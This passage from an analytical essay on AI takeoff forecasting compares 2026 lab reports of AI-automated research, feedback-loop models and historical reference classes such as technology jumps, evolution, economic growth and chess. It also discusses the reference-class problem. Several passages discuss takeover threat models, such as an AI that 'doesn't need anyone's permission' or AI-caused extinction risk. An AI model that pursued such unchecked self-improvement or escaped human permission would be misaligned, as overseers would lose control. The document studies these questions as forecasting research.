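where n is the number of workers and s is the share of the work that they can't divide between them. If a tenth of research has to wait for experiments or for the judgement of a few people, no number of agents can make it more than ten times faster. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, he says, but few people could think of 300 tasks for agents every day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions, which is the duplication that would lower λ.

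His remaining reason is that people decide which projects get compute, and they are unlikely to give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of it for their own experiments. He regards this organisational friction as minor but permanent.

A commenter on an earlier article, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, replied that the AI 2027 forecast already allows for much of this. The forecast's larger speed-ups come only once AI matches the best researchers, and such an AI could, by definition, do the messy work that Lambert describes. This is a good reply to his point about narrow research, which is mostly a reason to expect automation later. The reply doesn't answer the points about duplication and waiting for experiments, which would still apply after automation.

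Lambert doesn't estimate the share of research that can't be divided among agents, so his argument fits either a twofold or a twentyfold speed-up. His record is also mixed. In the earlier article, from 2025, he wrote that measured abilities were not accelerating, but Epoch AI later found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it tested.

### What the laboratories reported in 2026

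By 2026, AI systems were doing enough research for AI companies to start measuring it. Anthropic built an index that divides its research into 378 kinds of task, weights each by staff time, and rates how far AI has automated it. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and did none of the work fully autonomously.

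Anthropic publishes only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's own work carries risk.

Knowing that AI leads a quarter of the work isn't enough to work out how much faster research goes. Anthropic's August risk report addresses speed more directly. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company believes that AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The table sets this beside other figures from the same period. All are self-reported.

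| Measure | Reported change | Who reported it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research compute used to run AI for internal coding | 100-fold in six months | OpenAI, July 2026 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8-fold since 2024 | Anthropic | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Staff productivity with AI | About 4-fold | Anthropic's staff | Cunningham and colleagues |
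| Worker productivity with AI | 1.4- to 2-fold | Technical workers surveyed by METR | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Overall pace of AI research | Less than 2-fold | Anthropic | Benzinga |

The reported gains are smaller on measures that are closer to actual progress. OpenAI's 100-fold increase is in the compute it uses for AI labour, which may have started from a tiny share. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity figure is very likely too high.

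Even if staff were four times as productive, limited compute could explain why research hadn't doubled in speed. Suppose σ is 1 and compute has a weight of two-thirds, the figure Ho and Whitfill took from OpenAI's budget. Research effort then grows by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The two Anthropic figures are therefore consistent, though other explanations would fit them too.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

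Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to estimate whether AI progress could already accelerate without growth in staff or compute. In their model, better software raises AI's abilities, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort improves the software again. The loop sustains itself if

r × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained as software improves) > 1.

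They assume that software efficiency and research inputs both tripled each year, so they set r to 1. Epoch AI's data imply that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Each ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 15%.

The recent gain looks smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't shown any clear benefit from AI for engineers. The fourfold gain in productivity over those 16 points works out to about 9% a point, compounded. If productivity actually rose less than twofold, the gain was under 5% a point.

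But the 15% threshold depends on how fast AI software was already improving. If software improved tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, r doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% a point would be enough. If it improved twofold a year, the threshold rises to about 24%. The 9% gain is also an average over 16 points, and the benefit of each point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have exceeded the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger, though their numbers support the second claim better than the first.

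In a paper published in late October 2026, Tadepalli reaches a similarly uncertain result by a different method. He separates AI's capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, meaning how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

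To measure capability, he combines METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. In his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. This gives returns of 3.45 for capability, after he removes the part of the trend due to growing compute. The returns for efficiency are 1.07. Both exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he says the inputs are too uncertain to treat this as the probability of an explosion.

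Even in a model built around automation, the outcome depends heavily on how fast AI software has been improving. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli may overestimate the returns to research on efficiency, because he counts only staff as research input. Using Ho and Whitfill's combination of staff and compute instead would lower his estimate from 1.07 to about 0.8. His model also leaves out any bottleneck from compute for experiments or training, so it can't be used to answer the objections that Ho, Lambert, and Whitfill and Wu raise.

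### What would a break from the human rate look like?

If AI systems doing research were no longer limited to the rate of progress set by human researchers, software would improve faster than growth in staff and compute could explain. A rise in the share of work that AI leads wouldn't be enough to show this, and neither would a jump in test scores that came from spending more on training. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* goes further and argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development.

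They could still reveal a large effect eventually. Suppose software supplies half of the ECI's rise of about 15 points a year. If AI doubled the pace of software progress, the ECI would rise by 22 or 23 points a year, and after six months the best model would be only about 4 points above the old trend. Reasoning models produced a similar jump in 2024, when o1 scored about 5 points higher than the old trend would give seven months after GPT-4o. A doubling caused by automated research would therefore take a year or so to stand out from an ordinary invention.

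No such break has appeared in the public data. The best ECI score has stayed on a straight line since reasoning models arrived, and the speed-up at that time came before AI agents did much research. Anthropic's estimate of less than a doubling is consistent with that line. But the line is also consistent with AI's help having offset harder problems or slower growth in compute, since nobody knows what it would have looked like without that help.

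An acceleration could also begin in areas that broad tests barely measure. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making existing code run faster, and those gains can be large and then stop.

In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, which would be a clear break from the earlier trend. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) gave it 8%. Checking the answer would require knowing how much compute was used to train recent models, and the laboratories have published very little about that since 2024.

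## What other histories have been used to forecast takeoff?

People were forecasting takeoff decades before AI did enough research for a laboratory to measure. They compared it with inventions in general, the evolution of the human brain, the growth of the world economy, computers learning to play games, and the spread of electricity. Each is a reference class, as software is, but most don't measure how fast a technology becomes more efficient. The forecasts range from seconds to decades, partly because people were forecasting different things.

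### Does a weaker version always come first?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a very powerful one. The weaker system would already be transforming the world, so the stronger one would arrive during rapid change. He was generalising from ordinary technology, where a product that people badly want usually follows several worse ones.

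Christiano made this testable by stating it in terms of world output. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In a slow takeoff, growth would therefore rise from just under 3% a year to an average of 19% over four years before it reached 100% in a single year. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which criticises part of Christiano's argument, still describes his "slow" takeoff as much faster than any mainstream view predicts.

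Christiano expects even faster change in AI research itself. In September 2021 he debated takeoff with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects it to be far more sudden. Christiano guessed that once AI contributes about as much as people do, it would take around a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as useful. AI might double the speed of the whole field, double it again six months later, and again three months after that. So someone can accept Christiano's argument and still expect a software intelligence explosion.

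Yudkowsky objected that a precursor with 95% of the ideas may have far less than 95% of the effect. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Christiano replied that big surprises come from fields where hardly anyone has been trying. A large laboratory can leap ahead of a lone programmer much more easily than it could leap ahead of an industry that had spent trillions of dollars, because its rivals in that industry would already have found the easy improvements.

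### How often does technology jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) searched historical records for points where progress jumped ahead of its trend, and measured each jump in years. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a new invention that takes it to 800 adds 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the invention arrived 95 years early.

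Jumps of 10 to 100 years count as moderate and longer ones as large. The researchers called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends and finds 88 jumps of ten or more years of progress, from 63 events. Only ten of these events caused jumps that were both large and robust. They include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons. About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump, and these jumps made up 14% of a trend's total progress on average.

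A third is too high a rate for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a list of 50 technologies, 12 of which showed a big jump. If a third of those jumps proved large and robust on closer inspection, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%, and even that may be too high.

The details partly support both sides. Jumps were common in features that aren't the main point of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends in such features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. This is roughly what Christiano would predict, since people push harder on overall performance than on any one feature. The two AI trends were smooth. The best chess programs never got more than about four years ahead of their trend, and AlexNet's 2012 image recognition result was only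 a few years ahead of its trend, although that trend was based on just two earlier years of competition.

Yudkowsky can point to how some of the jumps happened. Early aeroplanes steadily became faster, but they couldn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When one did in 1919, planes were so much faster than ships that the record quadrupled at once. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in the military record in 1957. Steady progress can therefore produce a jump if it has no effect until it crosses a threshold. For AI, that threshold may be the ability to run its own research.

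But the survey is less informative about a software intelligence explosion than its subject suggests, because even a very fast takeoff could fail to count as a jump. The survey measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it represents. If AI software improves threefold a year, ten years of progress is a 59,000-fold gain. Yet if those ten years of progress happened in one year, as in the more extreme outcome in Davidson and Houlden's simulations, software would be only nine years ahead of trend, which is too little to count as a moderate jump.

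Changes in the rate of progress are a closer match. Grace counted 15 trends out of 38 in which the pace changed sharply, and in 14 of those 15, at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The next table shows five changes of pace from the survey, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Trend | Pace before | Pace after | Speed-up |
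|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced, after the printing press | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years | 2.4-fold |
| Airspeed record, from 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8-fold |
| Warmest superconductor, from 1987 | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year | 14-fold |
| Land speed record, with jet engines | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91-fold |
| Brightest artificial light, from the 1940s | About 0.5% a year | About 90% a year | About 130-fold |

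Davidson and Houlden assume that automating research would initially speed up software progress about eightfold. Speed-ups of that size have happened before, which makes the number somewhat more plausible but only weakly supports the forecast. The five trends come from a sample chosen for sudden change, and each sped up because people had found a new kind of machine or material, whereas AI software progress would have to speed up because of a new kind of researcher.

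### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, takes his main evidence from the history of the brain. If intelligence got harder and harder to improve, each step should have taken evolution far longer than the last. But it didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky admits that this version is grossly simplified, but he thinks a more careful one reaches much the same conclusion.

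He also thinks that size explains little of the difference between people and chimpanzees. Human brains have about four times the volume, but if enlarging an ancestor's brain had been enough, evolution could have produced humans sooner. The brain's methods probably improved. A fairly small number of genetic changes, selected for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, were enough to let people build nuclear power stations, and no number of chimpanzees can do a physicist's work. Takeoff models that treat AI researchers as interchangeable leave out this kind of improvement.

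Yudkowsky's picture of takeoff depends on a threshold, which he illustrates with the first nuclear reactor. Each neutron in it led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction would have died away if that number had been below 1, but at 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without the delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, but the example explains why he cares so much about delays. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories improves slowly, while one that can rewrite its own software reinvests its gains immediately.

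Christiano objects that evolution selected apes for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, and that traits can change abruptly when nothing is selecting for them. AI developers try directly to make their systems useful, so if some simple change would make an AI far more general, they should find it early, while the system is still weak. Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that this objection explains away the evidence from evolution without offering any in its place. He thinks evolution showed that a small change to a brain can unlock an enormous range of abilities, and that this is a fact about how minds work, regardless of what designs them or for what purpose.

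This reply establishes less than he needs. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* grants that such changes probably existed, but argues that what matters is whether human designers would miss them. Pope raises a different problem in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. (The "sharp left turn" is a supposed moment when AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields.) Most animals pass on only their genes, so whatever an individual learns dies with it. Humans found a way to hand down what they had learned, which produced enormous gains that earlier species had missed. Language models already learn from that accumulated record, so they can't get the same gains by discovering culture.

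Reasoning training provides one modest test from recent years. It was a fairly simple change with fairly broad effects, but o1's jump on the Epoch Capabilities Index put it only seven to eight months ahead of the trend. That looks much more like the gradual progress Christiano expected than like the gap between chimpanzees and people. Coding assistants have also improved through many versions, as he predicted in 2021. Yudkowsky said then that neither five years of stagnation nor a sudden leap would surprise him very much. Christiano complained that a view which allows almost anything beforehand shouldn't get credit when AI does something surprising, and that seems fair. By the same reasoning, several years of smooth progress can't count heavily against Yudkowsky, whose main claim is about what happens beyond the threshold.

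Evolution doesn't show how long takeoff would last either. Yudkowsky allows that the interval before superintelligence could be "months or years, or days or seconds". He and Christiano also disagreed about what forecasters should measure. When Christiano suggested tracking how fast the compute needed for a task falls, the fixed-level method behind several estimates of AI's software progress, Yudkowsky said it would be cool to know but not obviously relevant to anything important.

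### The growth of the world economy

The economist Robin Hanson looks for precedents in economic history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fits two million years of world output with three periods of steady exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. The economy grew by a factor of a few hundred during each period, and each new period's growth was about a hundred times as fast as the one before.

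An earlier note, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), gave the industrial economy's doubling time as 15 years. If each economy doubles a hundred times faster than the one before it, the doubling time was roughly 1,500 years for farming and 150,000 years for hunting, and the next economy would double every 55 days.

Hanson's forecasts have changed more than the historical record they are based on. In 1998 he expected the next growth mode to have a doubling time between one month and four years. The 2000 paper gives a doubling time of days. By 2008, in a blog post that Yudkowsky quotes, he had added the appearance of animal brains some 600 million years ago as an earlier transition, and his estimate was a week to a month. He also expected the next transition to take a few years at most. We should expect forecasts to vary this much when someone extrapolates from two or three transitions,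 because a small change in how he describes any of them changes the result a lot.

The same record can also be read as one continuous acceleration rather than a series of separate modes. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post on the blog where Christiano published *Takeoff Speeds*, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first eight doublings took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. An essay from the funder Open Philanthropy similarly describes an economy that has, on average, doubled faster as it grew. A software intelligence explosion with r above 1 would follow the same pattern.

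On average, each of the eight doublings took about 55% as long as the one before, and the eighth ended in 1975. If the pattern had continued, all the remaining doublings would have fitted into the next 18 years, and output would have become infinite around 1993. Instead, the ninth doubling took 20 years and the tenth has taken longer. The early figures are also uncertain. An error of a factor of two in the estimate for the year 0 would add or remove an entire doubling.

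Continuous acceleration describes the distant past reasonably well and the last half-century badly, while Hanson's modes are consistent with a long stretch of steady growth. People who favour acceleration reply that the slowdown has a cause that AI could remove. In the past, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further, until richer families began having fewer children. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* explains how AI might restore such a loop. If machines can do nearly all the work that people do, more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital, and standard growth models typically predict explosive growth.

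Ships are a smaller example of an accelerating trend that ended. Naval ships grew along a curve that, if extended, would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern*, a giant passenger ship that sailed a decade earlier, was about 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating one. It lost money for years. On many measures, nobody built a bigger ship for another four decades, according to Grace.

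Yudkowsky thinks Hanson's forecast is too slow. Hanson imagined that the next mode would come from software copies of human brains, which an owner could duplicate as soon as there were computers to run them. Yudkowsky thinks that extra workers are the least valuable use of more computing power, and that faster, larger and especially better-designed minds would matter more. Hanson answered that leaving these improvements out of his model doesn't mean he thinks they are negligible, because every model leaves out important things. That's true, but it leaves open how much faster the forecast growth would be if the model included them.

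The more serious limitation for a software takeoff is that Hanson measures the output of the whole economy. A laboratory could make its software a thousand times more efficient in a year while economic output barely changed. Millions of robots could also double output quickly without AI becoming any smarter.

### How long does AI take to pass through the human range?

A narrower comparison uses the time AI took to go from ordinary to top human ability in fields where it now beats everyone. In 2021 Christiano expected AI to move through this range slowly on many tasks, and he thought Yudkowsky's view implied that it would move quickly. The AI Futures group also uses such histories in its takeoff model.

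Chess has the longest record. A competent club player has an Elo rating of about 1,500, a grandmaster about 2,500 and the best players in the world about 2,850. At the historical pace of about 50 points a year, a program needs 27 years to go from club player to champion and 7 years to go from grandmaster to champion. (Computer and human ratings don't match exactly, so these are rough.)

When DeepMind announced AlphaGo, its strength was close to the existing trend for Go programs, even though it astonished people who followed the game. Go programs had already reached the level of strong amateurs by 2012, and the trend was an improvement of one stone a year. DeepMind estimated that the version of AlphaGo it announced about four years later was four or five stones stronger, and that about one of those stones came from using more compute during play. AlphaGo then closed the remaining gap to the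 best human players in only months, with the help of much more compute.

Yudkowsky treats AlphaGo as a clear break in the trend. Christiano attributes its progress to a sharp rise in effort, as a large, well-funded team took over from individuals and small groups. If he is right, crossing times from fields with little investment overstate how long AI will take in a field that already attracts heavy spending. The same histories could also understate that time, because games give a program a clear score and unlimited practice, which research does not.

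The chess record also needs adjusting for hardware, because faster computers supplied around half the gain. With fixed hardware, the step from grandmaster to champion would have taken about 14 years. The AI 2027 forecast assumes human researchers would need 5 years for a similar step, from AI that matches a typical researcher to AI that matches the best one. Using 14 years in its formula instead raises the time they would need for the next step, to a superintelligent AI researcher, from 19 years to about 114. With the forecast's own speed-ups, an AI workforce would take that next step in about 21 months instead of 3.5.

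The 21 months shouldn't be taken literally, because a grandmaster isn't really the chess equivalent of a typical AI researcher. But the calculation still shows that one of the most influential forecasts of a fast takeoff depends on a crossing time that is short compared with the best-documented case.

### Electricity and other general-purpose technologies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI with inventions such as electricity that eventually changed most of the economy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing new methods, building useful products with them, and the spread of those products through society. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until decades later, when they had redesigned their buildings and working methods around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor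 expect AI to change the economy over decades too, because there are limits to how fast companies and regulators can adapt.

This is a claim about adoption much more than about capability. We can't infer from electricity's slow spread how quickly engineers improved generators, let alone how quickly software would improve once AI worked on it. Many of the usual obstacles to adoption are missing inside an AI laboratory. The company that builds the tool is also the first to use it, and no regulator has to approve its use in writing code.

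Yudkowsky agrees with much of this. In the 2021 exchange he said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the time was spent getting permission to sell it, so an AI that did the design in an hour would make little difference. He concludes that world output could stay on trend until an AI appears that doesn't need anyone's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude nearly the opposite. They distinguish what an AI can do from its power to affect the world, and think people can keep control of that power. Christiano expects the lag to shrink as AI becomes more powerful, with an intermediate period in which AI spreads faster than it does now but not instantly.

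### Which of these histories conflict?

Slow adoption is compatible with a software explosion. A laboratory's software could improve enormously within a year while most companies were still working out how to use last year's models. The crossing times for chess and Go don't rule out a fast takeoff either, because human researchers set that pace, and automated researchers might make the same progress much faster.

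The forecasts disagree most sharply about world output, because several of them predict it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change over decades, while Hanson expects an economy that doubles in weeks. Hanson's forecast probably also fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. If the whole transition takes only a few years, there is hardly room for a complete four-year doubling first. Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether the systems just before the most powerful ones will have large effects. Knowing the exact rate at which AI software improved between 2018 and 2025 would not settle any of these disputes.

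| History | Who uses it | What it measures | Takeoff it suggests | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies in general | Christiano | World output | A four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling | Yudkowsky, Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Jumps in technology | AI Impacts | Years of past progress gained at once | Very large jumps are uncommon, and no length follows | None directly |
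| Human evolution | Yudkowsky | Abilities gained from small changes to brains | Seconds to years, perhaps with little economic warning | Christiano |
| Growth modes | Hanson | Doubling time of world output | A few years of transition, then doublings in days to a few years | Continuous acceleration, Christiano, Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Continuous acceleration | *Hyperbolic growth* | Doubling time of world output | Ever shorter doublings, if AI restores the feedback loop | Growth modes, Narayanan and Kapoor |
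| Passing through the human range | AI Futures group | Skill in one field | Years to decades at the pace of human research, less with AI researchers | None directly |
| General-purpose technologies | Narayanan and Kapoor | Adoption and economic effects | Decades | Christiano, Hanson and continuous acceleration, on output |

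## Can a reference class be chosen without assuming the answer?

People who forecast takeoff from growth modes, chess ratings or the spread of electricity all start from real records, but they disagree about which record AI belongs with. Better data on any one record wouldn't settle that disagreement. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and it is much older than AI.

### One case, many classes

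The English logician John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that anything belongs to many classes. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old smoker from Leeds will live another ten years. The insurer could look at 50-year-olds, at smokers or at people from Leeds, and each class has its own death rate.

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. By this rule, the insurer should prefer 50-year-old smokers to 50-year-olds in general, but shouldn't narrow the class to 50-year-old smokers on one street, because too few of them have died to give a reliable death rate. The rule gives no answer when two classes overlap but neither contains the other. If the man also has a rare heart condition, there may be good records for smokers and for people with the condition, but none for smokers who have it. Reichenbach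 advised looking for more cases in the overlap.

*On the preference for more specific reference classes* (Thorn, 2017) argues that a forecaster can often estimate the frequency in a narrow class from the frequency in a broader one. That seems reasonable if nothing suggests that the narrow class is unusual. It helps less if the forecaster narrowed the class because its members seemed different, as people usually do with AI.

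Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects every account of probability, not only those that define it as a frequency. If probability is a physical tendency, someone has to decide which features of the situation produce the tendency. If it comes from dividing the possibilities into equally likely ones, someone has to choose the division. People who treat probability as purely personal belief can avoid the problem, but only by giving up any guidance on what to believe. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case*, applies Hájek's point to medicine, where the hard part is deciding which objective facts should constrain a belief about one patient. Likewise, takeoff forecasters who call a 60% chance a judgement still have to say which records should constrain it.

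### Narrowing the class for AI

Reichenbach's rule works for the first few steps, from technology to software, then to machine learning, then to language models. Each class resembles future AI more closely than the one before. Language models are the narrowest of these classes with a substantial record, so the rule seems to support the standard estimate of threefold progress a year.

But the 231 models behind that estimate count as only one case. An insurer studying deaths can treat each person as a case, but the forecaster wants to know how fast a field improves, and language models are one field with one rate. Adding more models might make the estimate of that rate more precise, but it wouldn't show how much rates vary between fields of the same kind.

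The next narrower class, language models that AI systems improve on fixed hardware, is empty. That leaves two overlapping classes. One contains language models, whose research inputs all grew. The other contains fields in which research labour grew enormously while equipment stayed the same, and nobody has compiled statistics for it. The smoker with the heart condition raises the same problem, but here nobody can collect cases from the overlap until a takeoff begins.

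The insurer also has thousands of customers, so it can soon tell if it chose a class badly, because more or fewer of them die than it predicted. Takeoff would happen only once, so forecasters can't check their choice of class this way.

### The outside view and its record

The advice to start from a reference class comes more from psychology than from philosophy. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on decision-making. As he recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the members privately guessed that they needed about two more years. He then asked one of them, a curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had already known this but had still guessed about two years, and the team ended up taking eight.

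Kahneman and Amos Tversky called a forecast based on the details of the case the "inside view", and a forecast based on similar cases the "outside view". *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that people ignore past statistics because they are too quick to see their problems as unique. Kahneman doesn't treat the textbook project as proof, since he thinks the close match was a fluke. He also makes it a condition that the forecaster choose the reference class properly.

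Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, helped turn the idea into a planning method. A planner collects finished projects of the same kind, finds out how far each exceeded its budget, and raises the new budget accordingly. Flyvbjerg reports in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that the American Planning Association endorsed using the method alongside traditional forecasts in 2005.

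The evidence on reference class forecasting for ordinary projects is mostly favourable. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, the method gave the most accurate forecasts before the design was finished, but statistical methods did better afterwards. A study of road projects in Iceland found no strong reason to adopt it, because the existing forecasts were good enough. For 57 dams financed by the World Bank, it would have prevented some bad projects but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain. Another study found that it beat the alternatives only when the past projects closely resembled the new one.

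Project planners can test how similar past projects should be to the one they are forecasting. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, did this with 52 real projects. Matching on more properties made forecasts more accurate, but it also left fewer projects in each class, which made the results less reliable. A planner with dozens of finished projects can look for the best compromise, but a takeoff forecaster can't because there are no finished takeoffs to test against.

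### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) that the outside view would work much better if we had plenty of past takeoffs to learn from. He opens the piece with a claim he had heard and thinks is backwards, that any attempt to understand a takeoff has to use the outside view because nobody has seen one.

Kokotajlo also thinks the term "outside view" is now too vague to be useful. People had used it for extending trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The other uses seem credible because reference classes have worked well elsewhere. He accepts Yudkowsky's point that a reference class needs many cases that closely resemble the one being forecast, and that anything less is an analogy. He recommends dropping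 the term and naming the method instead.

By this standard, most comparisons with takeoff are analogies. Hanson uses three growth modes, and human intelligence evolved only once. Sherry and Thompson's 113 algorithm families are a decent sample but not a close match. Solvers and chess engines match more closely, but there are few of them. An analogy can still show that something is possible or suggest a mechanism, but the studies of dams and public buildings don't support it.

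One reader objected that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful word, and suggested asking people what they mean by it. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by his stronger advice. Another reader kept the terms to distinguish reasoning based on patterns from reasoning based on mechanisms. That distinction is useful, but takeoff forecasts mix the two. Extending METR's time horizons relies on a pattern. Asking whether r is above 1 relies on a mechanism, but forecasters estimate r from past patterns. Kokotajlo lists Cotra's forecast as an example of both the outside view and the inside view.

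### Reference class tennis

A common complaint is that debaters trade reference classes without getting any closer to agreement. One side cites the industrial revolution, for example, and the other responds with electricity. People can also redefine a class after the event to protect a theory.

Christiano's claim that crowded fields progress smoothly is testable only if someone defines the field's boundaries beforehand. When the Wright brothers flew, aviation was crowded if the field includes balloons and airships, but much less so if it includes only aeroplanes. Similarly, if a small team made a sudden leap in AI using a new technique, a defender of the claim could say that the technique had been an uncrowded field all along. The test also has to include the many small teams that failed, since looking only at the famous successes would make leaps seem common.

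Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, thinks the complaint is informative but not very damaging. Some classes are more plausible than others, their spread suggests a reasonable range, and comparing them shows which ones a conclusion depends on. That comparison is useful for takeoff forecasts. To get a rate above 200% a year from software outside AI, a forecaster has to rely mainly on textbook problems where a usable method replaced an impractical one. Getting an r of around 0.3 requires using the productivity of the whole economy or one of the lowest estimates of AI's own progress. Other people can then dispute those choices.

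### Matching cases on their causes

A forecaster could instead group cases by what caused their progress. The usual law of motion suggests that growth in research effort is one such cause. The five fields that Erdil and colleagues studied fit this surprisingly well, since fields whose research effort grew faster always had faster growth in efficiency too.

A straight line through the logarithms of the five fields' growth factors gives a rough prediction for a field whose inputs grew as fast as those of language models.

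| Measure of AI's research input | Yearly growth in input | Predicted yearly software progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff, lower estimate | 1.6-fold | 2.1-fold |
| OpenAI's staff, higher estimate | 2.3-fold | 3.3-fold |
| OpenAI's staff and compute | 3.2-fold | 5.0-fold |

The standard rate of threefold a year is therefore about what we would expect from software whose inputs grow this fast, though tenfold a year would still be unusual. The threefold rate looks high compared with those of solvers and chess engines largely because their inputs grew more slowly.

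This calculation is crude because it uses only five points and its inputs mix authors and tests. Only the first row lies within the range of the data, and two of the five fields are AI. Leaving those two out raises the predictions to about 2.5-, 4.7- and 8-fold, but the line then depends on three fields and must be extrapolated much further. The calculation also can't forecast a takeoff, which would lie far outside the data.

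Matching on research effort also assumes that research effort drives progress. Someone who thinks scale-dependent inventions drove AI's progress would want to compare it with other software whose problems grew in size as quickly as AI's training runs. Choosing a reference class then means choosing between causal theories. This is an improvement because experiments can test a causal theory, whereas nobody can test whether AI is "really" more like electricity or evolution.

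Matching on distance from limits is harder, because the best available estimate for AI, Davidson and Houlden's 6 to 16 powers of ten, is mostly guesswork. A forecaster who picks cases with similar room for improvement must first assume how far AI software can improve, which is much of what they are trying to forecast.

### Weighting several classes

A forecaster who can't choose one class can average several. Some project planners give more weight to the past projects that most resemble the new one. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, experts supply the weights in one version of this method, so the forecast still depends on their judgement.

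Freitas-Groff's survey is the most ambitious attempt to do this for AI, though it concerns catastrophe, not speed. He compares superhuman AI with new intelligent species, known extinction risks, earlier inventions, governments and companies, current AI systems, and defective products. Different ways of combining and interpreting these reference classes give estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070.

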